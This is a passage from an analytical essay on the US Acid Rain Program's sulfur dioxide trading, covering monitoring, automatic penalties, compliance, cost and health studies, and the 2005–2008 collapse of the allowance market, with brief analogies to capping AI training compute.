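Some plants do seem to overreport emissions as a result. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, found that reported sulfur dioxide emissions at NRG Energy's Limestone plant in Texas rose from about 4,500 tons in 2024 to some 17,000 in 2025. A company spokesman told him that a monitoring system had broken down and that EPA's substitution rules had made the plant report more than it emitted. An outsider would find this hard to confirm from the annual totals, but the rules are meant to err toward overreporting.

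Substitution is expensive for an owner only when allowance prices are high. An extra 12,500 tons would have cost almost $9 million at $700 an allowance. In EPA's 2023 auction, after the market had collapsed, one company bid two cents each for 125,000 allowances. At that price the extra tons would cost $250, too little to give the owner a reason to hurry a repair.

The principle would be easy to apply to computation. If a data center's logs had a gap, a regulator could charge it as if every chip had run at full speed during that time.

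### What the monitoring cost

*EPA Renews Acid-Rain Paperwork, Keeping the Forms Coming* (PolicyRisk, 2025) summarizes EPA's 2025 estimate that reporting for the program takes some 1,195 respondents about 1.76 million hours of work and costs them about $286 million a year. That averages about 1,500 hours and $240,000 each. The totals also cover permits, allowance transfers and nitrogen oxides, so monitoring sulfur dioxide alone costs less.

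EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2004 Progress Report* (2005) cites a study that put the whole program's cost in 2010 at about $3 billion a year in 2000 dollars. After inflation, the 2025 cost of monitoring and paperwork is roughly 5 percent of that. This cost looks far larger relative to current emissions. EPA's *Progress Report* (2024) puts 2023 emissions from units in the program at 647,000 tons. Monitoring and paperwork cost more than $400 for each of those tons.

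A few hundred thousand dollars a year would hardly matter to a frontier developer, provided that instruments of comparable accuracy existed for computation.

### One unit's year

Suppose the 40,000-ton unit starts with 35,000 allowances in its account. Its owner sends EPA a file of hourly readings after each quarter, and EPA's software checks the data for errors and gaps. The last quarterly report is due about a month after the year ends. For 2022, it was due on January 30, 2023, and owners could move allowances into their units' accounts until March 1, according to EPA's *2023 Key Program Dates*.

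The owner therefore has some weeks after learning the final total to make up the shortfall. It needs 5,000 allowances and buys 3,000. In the program's early years, such a purchase could take months and cost up to $5 an allowance in brokerage fees. From December 2001 the parties could record a transfer online, and by 2004 one broker put the fee at 50 cents an allowance, or $1,500 for this purchase.

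After the deadline, EPA freezes the accounts and compares each unit's emissions with its allowances, a step known as reconciliation. If a unit has 38,000 allowances but emitted 40,000 tons, EPA deducts all 38,000, which leaves 2,000 tons uncovered. The owner owes $2,000 for each of these tons, or $4 million, and EPA takes 2,000 allowances from a later year's allocation. This offset keeps total emissions over the years within the cap. Buying the missing allowances at $200 each would have cost the owner $400,000.

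Congress tied the $2,000-a-ton penalty to inflation. The Federal Register (2025) sets it at $5,053 a ton for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026, so a 2,000-ton shortfall in 2026 would cost $10.4 million.

### Why EPA didn't have to go to court

A sulfur shortfall is the amount by which the emissions an owner reported exceed the allowances in its account. The owner must pay the penalty for a shortfall "without demand", meaning that EPA doesn't have to ask for it, and the amount is the same whether the owner meant to cheat or miscounted. In an ordinary enforcement case, by contrast, an agency has to establish what a company did, and a judge or official then decides on a fine, often after weighing the company's good faith and past record, a process that either side can prolong.

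An automatic penalty does nothing about tons that an owner never reports, so the program still needed ordinary enforcement against false data. The penalty rules, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2025), preserve EPA's other powers under the Clean Air Act, including inspections and prosecution. EPA also had a lot of data to check. In 2004, the program covered 3,391 operating units, and if all of them had run all year, their owners would have filed about 30 million hourly records. The program began with floppy disks, paper forms and individual letters to plants about their mistakes. By 2004, EPA's software audited the files and sent owners automated feedback.

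Outsiders can check the data too, because EPA publishes the hourly readings. The agency recently, without explanation, stopped issuing the quarterly spreadsheet that made them easy to use. Reilly still extracted the 2025 figures from the underlying database with help from a former EPA employee, and NRDC, an environmental group, analyzed the same figures in *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump’s Free Pass to Pollute*.

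### How often owners fell short

One unit had too few allowances in 2003, according to EPA. In 2004, four units were short by a combined 465 tons, about one ton in every 22,000 emitted. Their owners paid a penalty of $2,963 a ton, about $1.4 million in total, and lost 465 future allowances. EPA (2006) reports no violations for 2005, and EPOnline's *SO2 Emissions from Power Plants Continue to Decrease* (2009) reports none at any of the 3,572 units in 2008. The table in EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) shows 100 percent compliance in 2022.

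The four owners who were short of allowances in 2004 probably didn't do it deliberately. Allowance prices rose from about $215 to $700 that year, so buying the missing allowances would have cost between $100,000 and $326,000, far less than the penalty. Plenty were for sale, since 6.9 million were left over at the end of the year. About half of these were in general accounts, which any company or individual can open and which don't count toward a unit's compliance. An owner could therefore have held enough allowances but failed to comply because some were in the wrong account.

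The penalty was also far larger than it needed to be to deter cheating, given how closely EPA monitored emissions. A violator in 2004 would have lost $2,963 plus an allowance worth up to $700 for each excess ton. According to economic theory, a detection chance of about one in five would have been enough to deter cheating when allowances cost $700, and about one in fifteen when they cost $215.

Perfect compliance in recent years is much weaker evidence. In 2023, covered units emitted about 7 percent of the annual cap, and allowances had cost pennies for years. Compliance took almost no effort, so those years can't show whether the penalty would still work under a tight limit. The years up to 2008 are a better test.

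A perfect score also can't rule out false readings, but air monitors that EPA, the National Park Service and state agencies run away from the plants provide some independent evidence. Average sulfur dioxide concentrations across the country fell 49 percent between 1990 and 2004. The largest single-year drop, 21 percent, came between 1994 and 1995, just as the program started. The air wouldn't have become cleaner if owners had cut emissions only on paper, but a few plants could still have underreported their emissions by 5 percent without anyone detecting it in the air.

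### Early cuts and the allowance bank

EPA's yearly figures show how many allowances the owners saved by cutting emissions early. In the table, the allowances available in a year are those issued for that year plus those saved from earlier years. Amounts are in millions, and the last column is the difference between the previous two, apart from rounding.

| Year | Allowances available | Tons emitted by covered units | Allowances left over |
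|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 1996 | 11.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 1997 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 1998 | 15.0 | 5.3 | 9.7 |
| 1999 | 16.6 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 2000 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| 2001 | 19.9 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| 2002 | 18.8 | 10.2 | 8.6 |
| 2003 | 18.2 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| 2004 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

During Phase I, owners received about 38 million allowances and used about 26 million. According to a federal assessment hosted by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, emissions in those years were 25 to 40 percent below the allowable level. The program's emissions jumped in 2000 because Phase II brought in roughly 3,000 additional units. Counting all of these units in both years, emissions fell from 12.5 million tons in 1999 to 11.2 million in 2000.

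Owners had a good reason to cut emissions early because an allowance saved in 1997 could cover a ton in 2002, when the standard emission rate would be less than half as high and the cheap cuts would presumably be gone. If cutting a ton cost $100 in 1997 and an allowance would be worth $200 in 2002, saving one earned about 15 percent a year. Without banking, an owner who had already met the Phase I limit could have gained from a further cut only by selling the allowance to someone who needed it that year, and few owners needed one.

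By the end of 2004, owners had emitted 4.8 million of the 11.7 million tons they held back in the 1990s. Lakes and people still benefited from several years of cleaner air before the tighter limit began.

The states with the highest emissions made large cuts, despite a worry that plants there would buy allowances instead. From 1990 to 2004, emissions fell by 1.1 million tons in Ohio, the largest emitter, and by more than 500,000 tons each in Illinois, Indiana and Missouri. Emissions rose in some states, but only by about 430,000 tons in total, compared with cuts of 5.9 million tons elsewhere.

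Annual SO₂ emissions from power plants in the program fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 10.3 million in 2004, 7.6 million in 2008 and about 5.1 million in 2010. They were down to 3.1 million by 2014, according to EPA's *SO₂ Trends* (2016), and to 647,000 by 2023, 96 percent below the 1990 level.

The trend has since reversed for coal plants, which produce nearly all of these emissions. According to Reilly's figures, they emitted about 597,000 tons in 2024 and 705,000 in 2025, an 18 percent increase. The cap did not prevent the increase because it is more than twelve times the 2025 total.

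### Whether trading caused the cuts

Emissions records and allowance accounts show what each unit emitted and who held which allowances, but not what the same plants would have emitted without the program or under ordinary emission standards with no trading. EPA's *Programs & Progress* attributes the fall in emissions to regulation, market factors and shifts in the industry, without estimating how much each contributed. EPA attributes most of the reduction since 2005 to control equipment at coal plants and to gas plants, which emit very little sulfur dioxide. Later regional rules also required cuts. After 2007, emissions were below the national cap every year, so the cap can't explain much of the later decline.

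The evidence that the program mattered is better for its first decade. Emissions fell sharply in 1995 and again in 2000, when new limits took effect. Between 1995 and 1998, emissions from units under the Phase I limits held steady at about 5.3 million tons, while emissions from all other power plants rose from about 6.6 million to 7.8 million. This comparison is suggestive but not controlled. Congress had picked the dirtiest units, which had the most to cut, and some companies may have shifted generation to plants that didn't yet need allowances. Low-sulfur coal was also becoming cheaper, and some plants could get it more easily than others.

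These compliance records do not separate the effect of trading from the effect of the cap. The market was active, with private parties making nearly 20,000 transfers of 15.3 million allowances in 2004, about half of them between unrelated companies. But total emissions could have been just as low if Congress had set the same cap and forbidden sales.

Title IV also limits nitrogen oxides, the other main cause of acid rain, and these limits offer a rough comparison with sulfur dioxide trading. Congress set an emission rate for each type of coal boiler, with no cap or allowances. Plants report nitrogen oxides under the same monitoring rules, and owners pay the same automatic penalty per ton. In 2004, all 989 coal units under these limits complied. Nitrogen oxide emissions from the program's units had fallen by about 3 million tons since 1990, to 3.8 million, a larger percentage cut than for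 sulfur dioxide.

The comparison is imperfect because companies could average the nitrogen oxide rates of their own units, a limited kind of trading that 620 units used to comply. Separate regional trading programs in the eastern states also accounted for part of the decline. Still, the comparison suggests that accurate monitors and an automatic penalty produced the high compliance, and that a limit on compute could use both without letting developers trade. If trading made its own contribution to the sulfur program, it would show up in the cost of the cuts.

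## Studies of what the program cost and saved

The Acid Rain Program cost far less than people predicted in 1990, but that difference doesn't measure what trading saved. A program can also cost less than forecast because the forecasters were wrong or because low-sulfur coal became cheaper, even if no allowances are sold. To measure the savings from trading, economists have to compare the program's cost with the likely cost of making the same cuts under a rule that allowed no sales. The program's admirers often credit trading for the low cost. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, wrote of Phase I that the allowance market had "done what markets do best: drive down costs". *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) made the comparison and gave trading much less credit than government officials had.

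### Forecasts and later estimates

Every figure for the program's actual cost comes from a model or a survey, because the cost depends on what utilities would have spent without the law. A utility's accounts record what it paid for low-sulfur coal, but not what it would otherwise have paid for higher-sulfur coal.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1989 | Full program with trading | $2.7–6.2 billion |
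| EPA, 1990 | Full program with trading | $2.3–5.9 billion |
| General Accounting Office, 1994 | Full program with trading | $2.2 billion |
| Electric Power Research Institute, 1998 | Full program | $1.7 billion |
| Resources for the Future, 1998 | Full program | $1.1 billion |
| Carlson and colleagues, 2000 | Cheapest way to meet the cap in 2010 | $1.04 billion |
| Carlson and colleagues, 2000 | Actual cuts in 1995 and 1996 | $832 million and $910 million |

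The EPA and Carlson figures are in 1995 dollars. In their 2012 history, Chan, Stavins and colleagues quote EPA's 1990 forecast as $6.1 billion, close to the top of the range here. Ellerman and colleagues surveyed the industry and put the 1995 cost at $728 million, reasonably close to the estimate from Carlson's model. EPA's 2004 progress report cited a higher figure, $3 billion a year, but that covers the whole program, which also limits nitrogen oxides.

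Costs came in below forecast. Carlson's estimate of $1.04 billion for 2010 is 55 to 82 percent below EPA's 1990 range. The estimate somewhat overstates the gap because it assumes that utilities find the cheapest possible set of emissions cuts, and in 1995 and 1996 they spent 50 to 60 percent more than that set would have cost.

Carlson and colleagues also reran their model with 1989 coal prices and technology to see how much of the error those two factors explain. The figures below are for 2010, in billions of 1995 dollars. Under the uniform rate, every plant must meet the same limit in pounds per million BTU, by any method it chooses.

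| Assumptions | Cost with a uniform rate | Cost with ideal trading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 coal prices and technology | 2.67 | 1.90 | 0.77 |
| 1995 coal prices and technology | 2.23 | 1.51 | 0.72 |
| 1995 coal prices, technology still improving | 1.82 | 1.04 | 0.78 |

Cheaper coal and better technology reduced the program's cost by about $860 million with trading, and would have reduced it by about $850 million under a uniform emission rate. Under 1989 assumptions about coal prices and technology, cutting the last ton would have cost $560, close to EPA's 1990 forecast of $579 to $760. The forecasters' main mistake was therefore probably missing the fall in coal prices and the progress in technology.

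The saving from trading hardly changes from row to row. Carlson and colleagues argue that it shrank over time because cheaper freight made plants' costs more alike, and their estimate of $784 million is far below the $3.1 billion that the General Accounting Office had predicted. But the saving declines little in their own model. One reason may be that the 1989 row assumes a slightly looser cap, which leaves less for trading to save. The cap is looser in that row because smokestack monitors recorded about 7 percent more sulfur dioxide than the older engineering estimates.

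EPA also overestimated how much sulfur dioxide utilities would have to cut. Emission rates fell between 1989 and 1993, before the program began, which left about 2 million fewer tons to remove. EPA expected utilities to add scrubbers to 37 existing units, but they added them to 28, and the cost of scrubbing fell by half.

### What a low allowance price shows

Government officials used a simpler test, comparing predictions with results. In March 1997 EPA Administrator Carol Browner said that industry had predicted allowances would cost $1,500 and that they were selling for less than $100. Janet Yellen, chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, made a similar comparison to Congress a year later.

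Carlson and colleagues reply that the comparison shows only that the forecasts were too high. It also compares different years. The forecasts were for Phase II, after the market had settled, and an allowance is worth less in 1997 than the price it will bring in 2010. If EPA's forecast of $579 to $760 applied to 2010 and the real interest rate was 8 percent, the equivalent price in 1997 was about $210 to $280. A price of $100 is still less than half of that, but the gap is much smaller than Browner's fifteenfold one.

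An allowance price close to the least-cost level does not mean the market worked well. Carlson and colleagues calculated that if utilities had reduced emissions as cheaply as possible, cutting the last ton would have cost $101 in 1995 and $71 in 1996. Allowances sold for about $90. Yet utilities spent $280 million more than necessary in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996. The companies that traded set the price, while many others ignored the market and paid for cuts that another company could have made for less.

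Allowance prices can be low because utilities wasted money on investment. *An interim evaluation of sulfur dioxide emissions trading* (1998) concludes that utilities invested too much because they had expected the wrong prices, and that allowance prices therefore substantially understate the cost of cutting emissions. Once a utility has built a scrubber, it saves money by running it as long as removing another ton costs less than an allowance. The extra cuts leave more allowances for sale and push the price down, and the price no longer reflects what the scrubber cost to build.

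### Railroads and western coal

Until 1976 a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, set railroad freight rates. Two laws unrelated to pollution, passed in 1976 and 1980, let railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts with customers. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, the average cost of shipping coal from the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana, to midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993.

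Powder River coal is low in sulfur and cheap to mine, but it lies a long way from most coal plants, so freight costs largely determined which plants could use it. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) estimated the delivered price of each type of coal around 2002, in 1995 cents per million BTU. (The lead author is not the Chan of the 2012 history.) Burning the Powder River coal releases about 0.8 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU, compared with about 5.7 pounds for the Appalachian coal.

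| Region of the plant | Powder River Basin coal | High-sulfur northern Appalachian coal |
|---|---|---|
| West | 86 | 149 |
| Midwest | 97 | 116 |
| South | 129 | 118 |
| Northeast | 135 | 112 |

At a midwestern unit that burns 30 trillion BTU a year, switching from the Appalachian coal to the Powder River coal would cut emissions by about 74,000 tons and the fuel bill by $5.6 million. The same switch at a northeastern unit would add $6.9 million to the fuel bill, or about $94 for each ton cut. The owner would also have to modify a boiler built for eastern coal, but utilities found cheap ways to do this.

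Many plant owners could save money by switching to lower-sulfur coal, and some had already done so. Others were bound by long-term contracts, which still accounted for 80 percent of coal purchases in 1995. In some states, utilities could pass fuel costs on to customers, so they had little reason to look for cheaper coal. Carlson and colleagues estimate that by 2010, 57 percent of the emission cuts at plants that switched coal would come from switches that saved money.

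Sulfur dioxide emissions from the units that the program later covered fell between 1985 and 1993, mainly because of Powder River coal. *Markets for Clean Air* (2000), a book by Ellerman and colleagues on the program's first three years, attributes about a third of the cuts in the early years to railroad deregulation and the rest to the program. Schmalensee and Stavins cite this estimate. If it is right, about a third of the cuts would have happened without the law, and comparing emissions with their 1980 or 1990 level overstates the program's effect.

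The program may also have influenced the coal market somewhat. Mine owners outside the West responded to western competition and changing demand by opening seams of medium-sulfur coal. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that allowance trading might have sped up the changes in fuel prices and technology, in which case their method understates trading's contribution.

### Coal switching and scrubbers

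Most of the Phase I units complied by changing their coal:

| Method | Share of the 263 units | Share of the emissions cut |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to or blending in low-sulfur coal | 52% | 59% |
| Installing a scrubber | 10% | 28% |
| Obtaining extra allowances and using lower-sulfur coal | 32% | 9% |
| Closing the unit | 3% | 2% |
| Other methods | 3% | 2% |

Scrubbers accounted for nearly three times as much of the cut in sulfur dioxide emissions as would be expected from their number, because a scrubber removes most of the sulfur dioxide from whatever coal the plant burns. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimate that installing a scrubber cost $346 per kilowatt of generating capacity, or $173 million for a 500-megawatt unit.

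Congress and the states encouraged utilities to build scrubbers, an expensive way to comply. Bonus allowances for plants that installed them came to 3.5 million. Some state regulators promised in advance that utilities could charge customers for a scrubber but left it unclear whether they could charge for other ways of complying. In many states, a utility could not recover the price of an allowance until it used the allowance. These rules steered utilities toward scrubbers and away from the allowance market, which helped keep costs above the minimum.

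Some scrubbers look like mistakes. At 14 of the units that Chan, Chupp and colleagues modeled, owners installed scrubbers after 1995 that cost between $247 and $1,702 for each ton of sulfur dioxide removed, while an allowance to emit a ton cost about $160 in 2002. These 14 scrubbers added about $88 million to that year's costs.

### What trading saved

Carlson and colleagues used records from 1985 to 1994 to estimate each generating unit's cost of cutting one more ton by switching coal. They then calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given emissions total, the cost of reaching it under a uniform emission rate, and the cost of what utilities actually did. Cutting one more ton cost an average of $121 at Phase I units in 1994 and $1,092 at the units that joined in Phase II. Costs also varied much more among the Phase II units, so the researchers expected trading to save far more after 2000.

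In *What Did the Market Buy?* (2003), Keohane estimated how plant owners decided whether to install scrubbers, then simulated the decisions they would have made under a uniform emission rate.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues were the first to estimate Phase II savings from what utilities actually did. They chose 2002 because the rules were then in full force and EPA had not yet announced the stricter ones that followed. Their sample was 761 coal units, all old enough to be exempt from the federal standards for new plants. Each owner could choose among 36 combinations of coal regions, with or without a scrubber, and the economists used the observed choices to estimate how owners weighed the costs. They then simulated a uniform emission rate that gave the same total emissions, about 7.1 million tons. Under that rate, 204 units would have had to cut further, most by buying cleaner, more expensive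 coal.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues also report the savings that Ellerman and colleagues estimated. The percentages in this table are shares of what the alternative rule would have cost, and a minus sign means the program cost more than that rule.

| Study | Rule compared with trading | Period | Saving per year (1995 dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues | Uniform rate | 1995, if trading had been ideal | $250 million | 31% |
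| Carlson and colleagues | Uniform rate | 1995, actual | −$30 million | −4% |
| Carlson and colleagues | Uniform rate | 1996, if trading had been ideal | $206 million | 27% |
| Carlson and colleagues | Uniform rate | 1996, actual | −$133 million | −17% |
| Carlson and colleagues | Uniform rate | 2010, if trading is ideal | $784 million | 43% |
| Carlson and colleagues | Scrubbers required | 2010, if trading is ideal | $1.6 billion | 60% |
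| Ellerman and colleagues | Uniform rate | Phase I | $360 million | |
| Ellerman and colleagues | Uniform rate | Phase II | $1.92 billion | |
| Chan, Chupp and colleagues | Uniform rate | 2002 | $186–200 million | About 17% |

In its first two years, the program probably cost slightly more than a uniform emission rate would have. Carlson and colleagues don't find this alarming, because utilities had never managed anything like allowances, many had coal contracts they could not leave, and some of the apparent waste may have been the cost of adjusting. Trades between separate utility companies doubled every year through 1997.

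The 2002 result deserves the most weight because it is based on choices that utilities made once the market was mature. It is the smallest of the positive estimates, and Chan, Chupp and colleagues call it a lower bound because they could not count the benefit of banking or any improvement in scrubbers that trading may have encouraged.

### Why the estimates run from 15 to 90 percent

Schmalensee and Stavins, citing Carlson, Ellerman and Keohane, write that the program saved at least 15 percent and perhaps as much as 90 percent. The range is wide mostly because the economists compared the program with different alternative rules and in different years, and because some calculated what trading could save while others calculated what it did save.

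The estimated saving depends most on which alternative rule the program is compared with. In 1983 members of Congress proposed requiring scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants, and studies at the time put the cost at $7.9 billion to $11.5 billion a year in 1995 dollars. Carlson's $1.04 billion is 87 to 91 percent below those figures and 43 percent below the cost of a uniform rate that lets plants choose their coal. Part of the larger saving comes only from the fall in the cost of scrubbing since 1983. The magazine Choices (2005) gives a saving of up to $1 billion a year against the alternatives that policymakers considered, which falls between Carlson's estimates for a uniform rate and for required scrubbers.

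The year matters because the cap tightened over time. In 2002 owners were still using saved and purchased allowances, and the 761 units emitted 40 percent more than their allocations for the year. The uniform rate that matches those emissions is about 2.1 pounds per million BTU. Many plants could meet that rate cheaply, which left little for trading to save. Carlson's estimate for 2010 assumes a stricter rate of 1.2 pounds.

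Economists who defend the larger figures say that comparing the program with a uniform emission rate understates its savings, because Congress might have required scrubbers instead. In the 1980s members of Congress introduced more than 70 bills to cut sulfur dioxide, and some would have required scrubbers at every plant, as the 1977 amendments already did for new plants. A scrubber mandate would have kept utilities from saving money by switching to cheap western coal, so some of that saving is due to the program even though the railroads made it possible.

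Carlson and colleagues estimate that a trading program would save $1.6 billion compared with requiring scrubbers. About half of that comes from moving to a uniform emission rate, which lets companies choose how to comply, and the other half comes from trading. The estimate is therefore a good argument for that flexibility and a weaker one for trading.

Trading may still have encouraged some innovation that a uniform rate would not have. For example, utilities learned to blend high-sulfur and low-sulfur coal. Blending alone generally could not bring a plant down to the required rate, so it would have been of little use under a uniform rate. With trading, a plant could use a blend and buy allowances for the rest. Carlson and colleagues accept that this probably makes their estimate of the saving too low.

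### Health benefits that Congress did not expect

Congress wanted to protect lakes and forests, and some studies in 1990 predicted that the program's benefits would roughly equal its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins collected later estimates, which range from $59 billion to $116 billion a year for the benefits and from $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year for the costs. More than 95 percent of the benefits are to human health. Sulfur dioxide turns into sulfate particles less than 2.5 micrometers across in the air, and most of the evidence that breathing such particles shortens lives appeared in the decade after Congress acted.

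Lakes and forests gained much less, because acidified ecosystems take far longer to recover than scientists had thought. But at least one study found that ecosystem recovery was worth more than the program cost.

The size of the health benefit depends heavily on the value economists put on preventing a death. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimate that the sulfur dioxide power plants still emitted in 2002 caused about 21,000 deaths. If each death is valued at $6 million in 2000 dollars, the damage was about $120 billion, including smaller effects on health. At $2 million a death, it was $46 billion. If the lowest estimate of the program's benefits shrank in the same proportion, it would be about $23 billion a year, still more than ten times the highest estimate of the cost. The program was therefore almost certainly worth its cost.

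But these benefits came from the cuts, and a uniform emission rate with the same total would have produced nearly all of them. Chan, Stavins and colleagues argue that trading deserves indirect credit, because without it neither the Bush administration nor Congress would have accepted a cut of ten million tons. This seems plausible, since White House staff chose the target by looking at costs, but nobody can test it. Benefits this large also mean the cap was much too loose, and a better-informed Congress might have set a lower one.

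### Where trading moved the pollution

Chan, Chupp and colleagues used a model of air movement, population and death rates to see whether trading had moved pollution toward people.

Health damage from the 761 units was $170 million lower under the program than under a uniform rate, a difference of 0.2 percent and about 25 deaths. But these units emitted 7 million tons in 2002 with allocations for only 5 million, and their owners covered about two thirds of the gap by buying allowances from other plants. This first comparison does not account for where those allowances came from.

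The economists therefore made a second comparison, calculating the damage if every unit in the program had emitted only what its own allowances and savings covered. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases, and only their location differed. With trading, the damage was $2.1 billion, or 1.8 percent, higher and there were 386 more deaths. (The working-paper version gives $2.4 billion in 2000 dollars.) Under other assumptions about deaths and their value, trading increased the damage by $750 million to $3.4 billion.

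Trading moved pollution toward crowded areas because the plants that could cut emissions cheaply tended to be in sparsely populated ones. Western plants were close to low-sulfur mines, so they could cut cheaply and sell allowances. Plants in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia were far from those mines, so they bought allowances, and their smoke drifts over the crowded East Coast. Damage rose by 1 to 5 percent in most of the counties where it increased, and by 5 to 10 percent in central and eastern Pennsylvania, northern Virginia and most of Maryland.

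Chan, Chupp and colleagues warn against comparing the $2.1 billion in damage with the $200 million that trading saved and concluding that trading did more harm than good. The damage figure covers every unit in the program, while the saving covers only 761 of them. The no-trade case is also artificial because it assumes that clean plants would have emitted everything their allowances permitted, although other rules kept many of them well below that level. Without trading, some of those allowances might have gone unused and total emissions might have been lower, which would make trading look worse. Nobody has estimated the cost of that case, so the net effect of trading is unknown.

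Schmalensee and Stavins point out that the program created no significant "hot spots", or places where trading pushed concentrations unacceptably high. That is compatible with the finding on deaths, because a small increase in concentrations spread over millions of people can kill several hundred of them without creating a hot spot. Schmalensee and Stavins also accept that Congress could have improved the program by requiring more allowances for a ton that does more harm. If a ton emitted in Pennsylvania did twice the damage of a ton emitted in Wyoming, a Pennsylvania plant would have to surrender two Wyoming allowances for each ton it emitted. The regulator would then have to estimate the damage from each plant, which isn't necessary in a simple market in tons.

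### A market with no cheap substitute

A regulator who caps something with no substitute like low-sulfur western coal should expect the cap to cost more than the sulfur record suggests. In Carlson's model, the cost nearly doubles under 1989 coal prices and technology, and even in 1989 utilities could switch to some low-sulfur coal. Low-sulfur coal became scarcer in 2005, when track failures disrupted deliveries from the Powder River Basin. By December, it cost three times as much in the Midwest as a year earlier, and some companies went back to eastern coal and needed more allowances. The allowance price passed $1,200 that year, although hurricanes and the prospect of a stricter federal rule also raised it.

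The sulfur cost forecasts were too high partly because forecasters missed a fall in coal prices that had already begun, so the error is no reason to assume that industry is exaggerating the cost of a new cap. For training compute, methods that need less computation may be the closest equivalent to cheaper coal, but they might not make the models less dangerous.

Trading can save money even when every option is expensive, as long as costs differ between companies, as they did for the two AI developers in the earlier example.

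The most relevant comparison for compute is between trading and a uniform emission rate. A uniform rate lets each plant choose how to comply, much as a fixed quota that cannot be sold would let a developer choose which models to train and how. The sulfur studies suggest that trading saved roughly 17 percent relative to a uniform rate in a mature market, perhaps 40 percent under a tight cap if trading worked perfectly, and nothing in the first two years. A compute market would have far fewer traders, and AI can change a great deal in two years.

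The finding on deaths may apply most directly to compute limits. Sulfur allowances went to the plants where cuts were most expensive, and those plants happened to be upwind of the most people. Compute quotas would go to the developers who expect to gain the most from a large training run. If those developers also build the most dangerous models, trading would increase the danger even though total computation stayed the same.

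## Case histories: the end of the sulfur market and three other trading programs

The price of a sulfur allowance fell from more than $1,200 to pennies within seven years, even though owners still measured their emissions, EPA still balanced the accounts and compliance was nearly complete. The market collapsed because of other parts of the Clean Air Act and how the courts read them. Three other trading programs covered smog in Los Angeles, carbon dioxide in Europe and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They differed from the sulfur program in size, instruments and penalties, so comparing them with it gives a rough test of which of its conditions mattered.

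### A cap that EPA could not lower

Congress wrote the sulfur cap into the statute and gave EPA no power to change it. This was becoming a problem by the late 1990s, as evidence mounted that fine particles formed from sulfur dioxide killed people. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, it was widely understood that other provisions of the Clean Air Act would require deeper cuts than Title IV did.

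Low allowance prices also suggested that the cap could be lowered. Forecasters had expected much higher prices, but EPA's *Allowance Markets Assessment* (2009) shows that allowances generally sold for less than $200 until late 2003. A regulator with authority over the cap could have lowered it in response, but EPA lacked that authority.

In early 2002 President George W. Bush asked Congress to pass the Clear Skies Act, which would have tightened the cap. Allowance prices hardly moved, which suggests traders didn't expect the bill to pass. It died in committee in March 2005.

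### The 2005 rule and the price spike

EPA then turned to Title I of the act, which forbids emissions in one state from contributing significantly to another state's failure to meet air quality standards. In spring 2005 it issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule for 28 states and the District of Columbia to cut sulfur dioxide emissions about 70 percent below their 2003 level.

EPA kept the number of allowances the same but raised the number a plant had to surrender for each ton. In states that joined the rule's trading program, a plant would surrender two allowances per ton from 2010 and nearly three from 2015. Allowances issued for years before 2010 would still cover a full ton each.

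The unit with 18,000 allowances a year could cover 9,000 tons with its 2010 allowances and about 6,300 with its 2015 allowances. But 18,000 allowances saved from 2009 would still cover 18,000 tons. A saved allowance was therefore worth two new ones in 2010, so owners had a strong reason to keep theirs and buy more. In effect, owners in the old market were trading to comply with the future rule years before it applied to anyone.

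The spot price, for allowances usable immediately, was $171.80 at EPA's 2003 auction. The average winning bid was $273 in 2004 and $703 in 2005. On the open market, allowances passed $1,200 in 2005, and EPA's monthly averages briefly reached the $1,600 range that December.

A tighter limit justified some of this increase, but probably not all of it. EPA's model put the value of a saved allowance at $736 in 2010. Discounted at 8 percent a year, that is about $500 in 2005, less than a third of the December price.

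EPA interviewed the most active traders and offers several explanations for the rest. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita hit the Gulf Coast in August and September 2005, and natural gas became expensive. Gas was one of the few alternatives to coal at short notice, because a scrubber took two or three years to install. Utilities were also cautious. State regulators still set prices for close to 70 percent of generating capacity, and a utility that wanted to pass on the cost of allowances had to show that buying them had been prudent. Outside consultants supplied the justification, several valuing allowances at $800 to $1,000 and a few at $2,000 or more.

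It is less clear whether there were too few allowances for sale. Owners held 6.2 million saved allowances at the end of 2005, and EPA found no drop in trading volume and no sign that thin trading had raised the price. Schmalensee and Stavins cite a later study that found instead that tax rules and utility regulation kept many saved allowances off the market and amplified the price spike. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since a large stock of saved allowances doesn't help buyers if its owners won't sell. EPA also had some stake in the answer, because it wrote its paper to address critics who thought allowance prices were too volatile.

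Prices fell quickly in 2006. Gas became cheaper, some holders sold large amounts, and traders realized that utilities were installing the scrubbers the new rule would require. The clearing price, the lowest successful bid, fell from $860.07 at EPA's 2006 auction to $433.25 at the 2007 auction.

Something similar had happened in a smaller market, where northeastern states had traded permits for summer nitrogen oxide emissions since 1999. A stricter federal program replaced theirs in 2003, and prices rose from January, peaked in April and then fell back. Some owners had delayed installing controls because litigation had put the new program in doubt, and then had to hurry. In both markets, the price was most volatile when a new limit was coming and its terms were uncertain.

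### The 2008 ruling

North Carolina challenged the 2005 rule because it wanted a guarantee that upwind states would clean up the pollution they sent it. Several utilities also challenged the rule, to protect the value of their allowances. On July 11, 2008, in *State of North Carolina v. EPA*, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) agreed with both and voided the whole rule. Two parts of the court's reasoning matter for trading.

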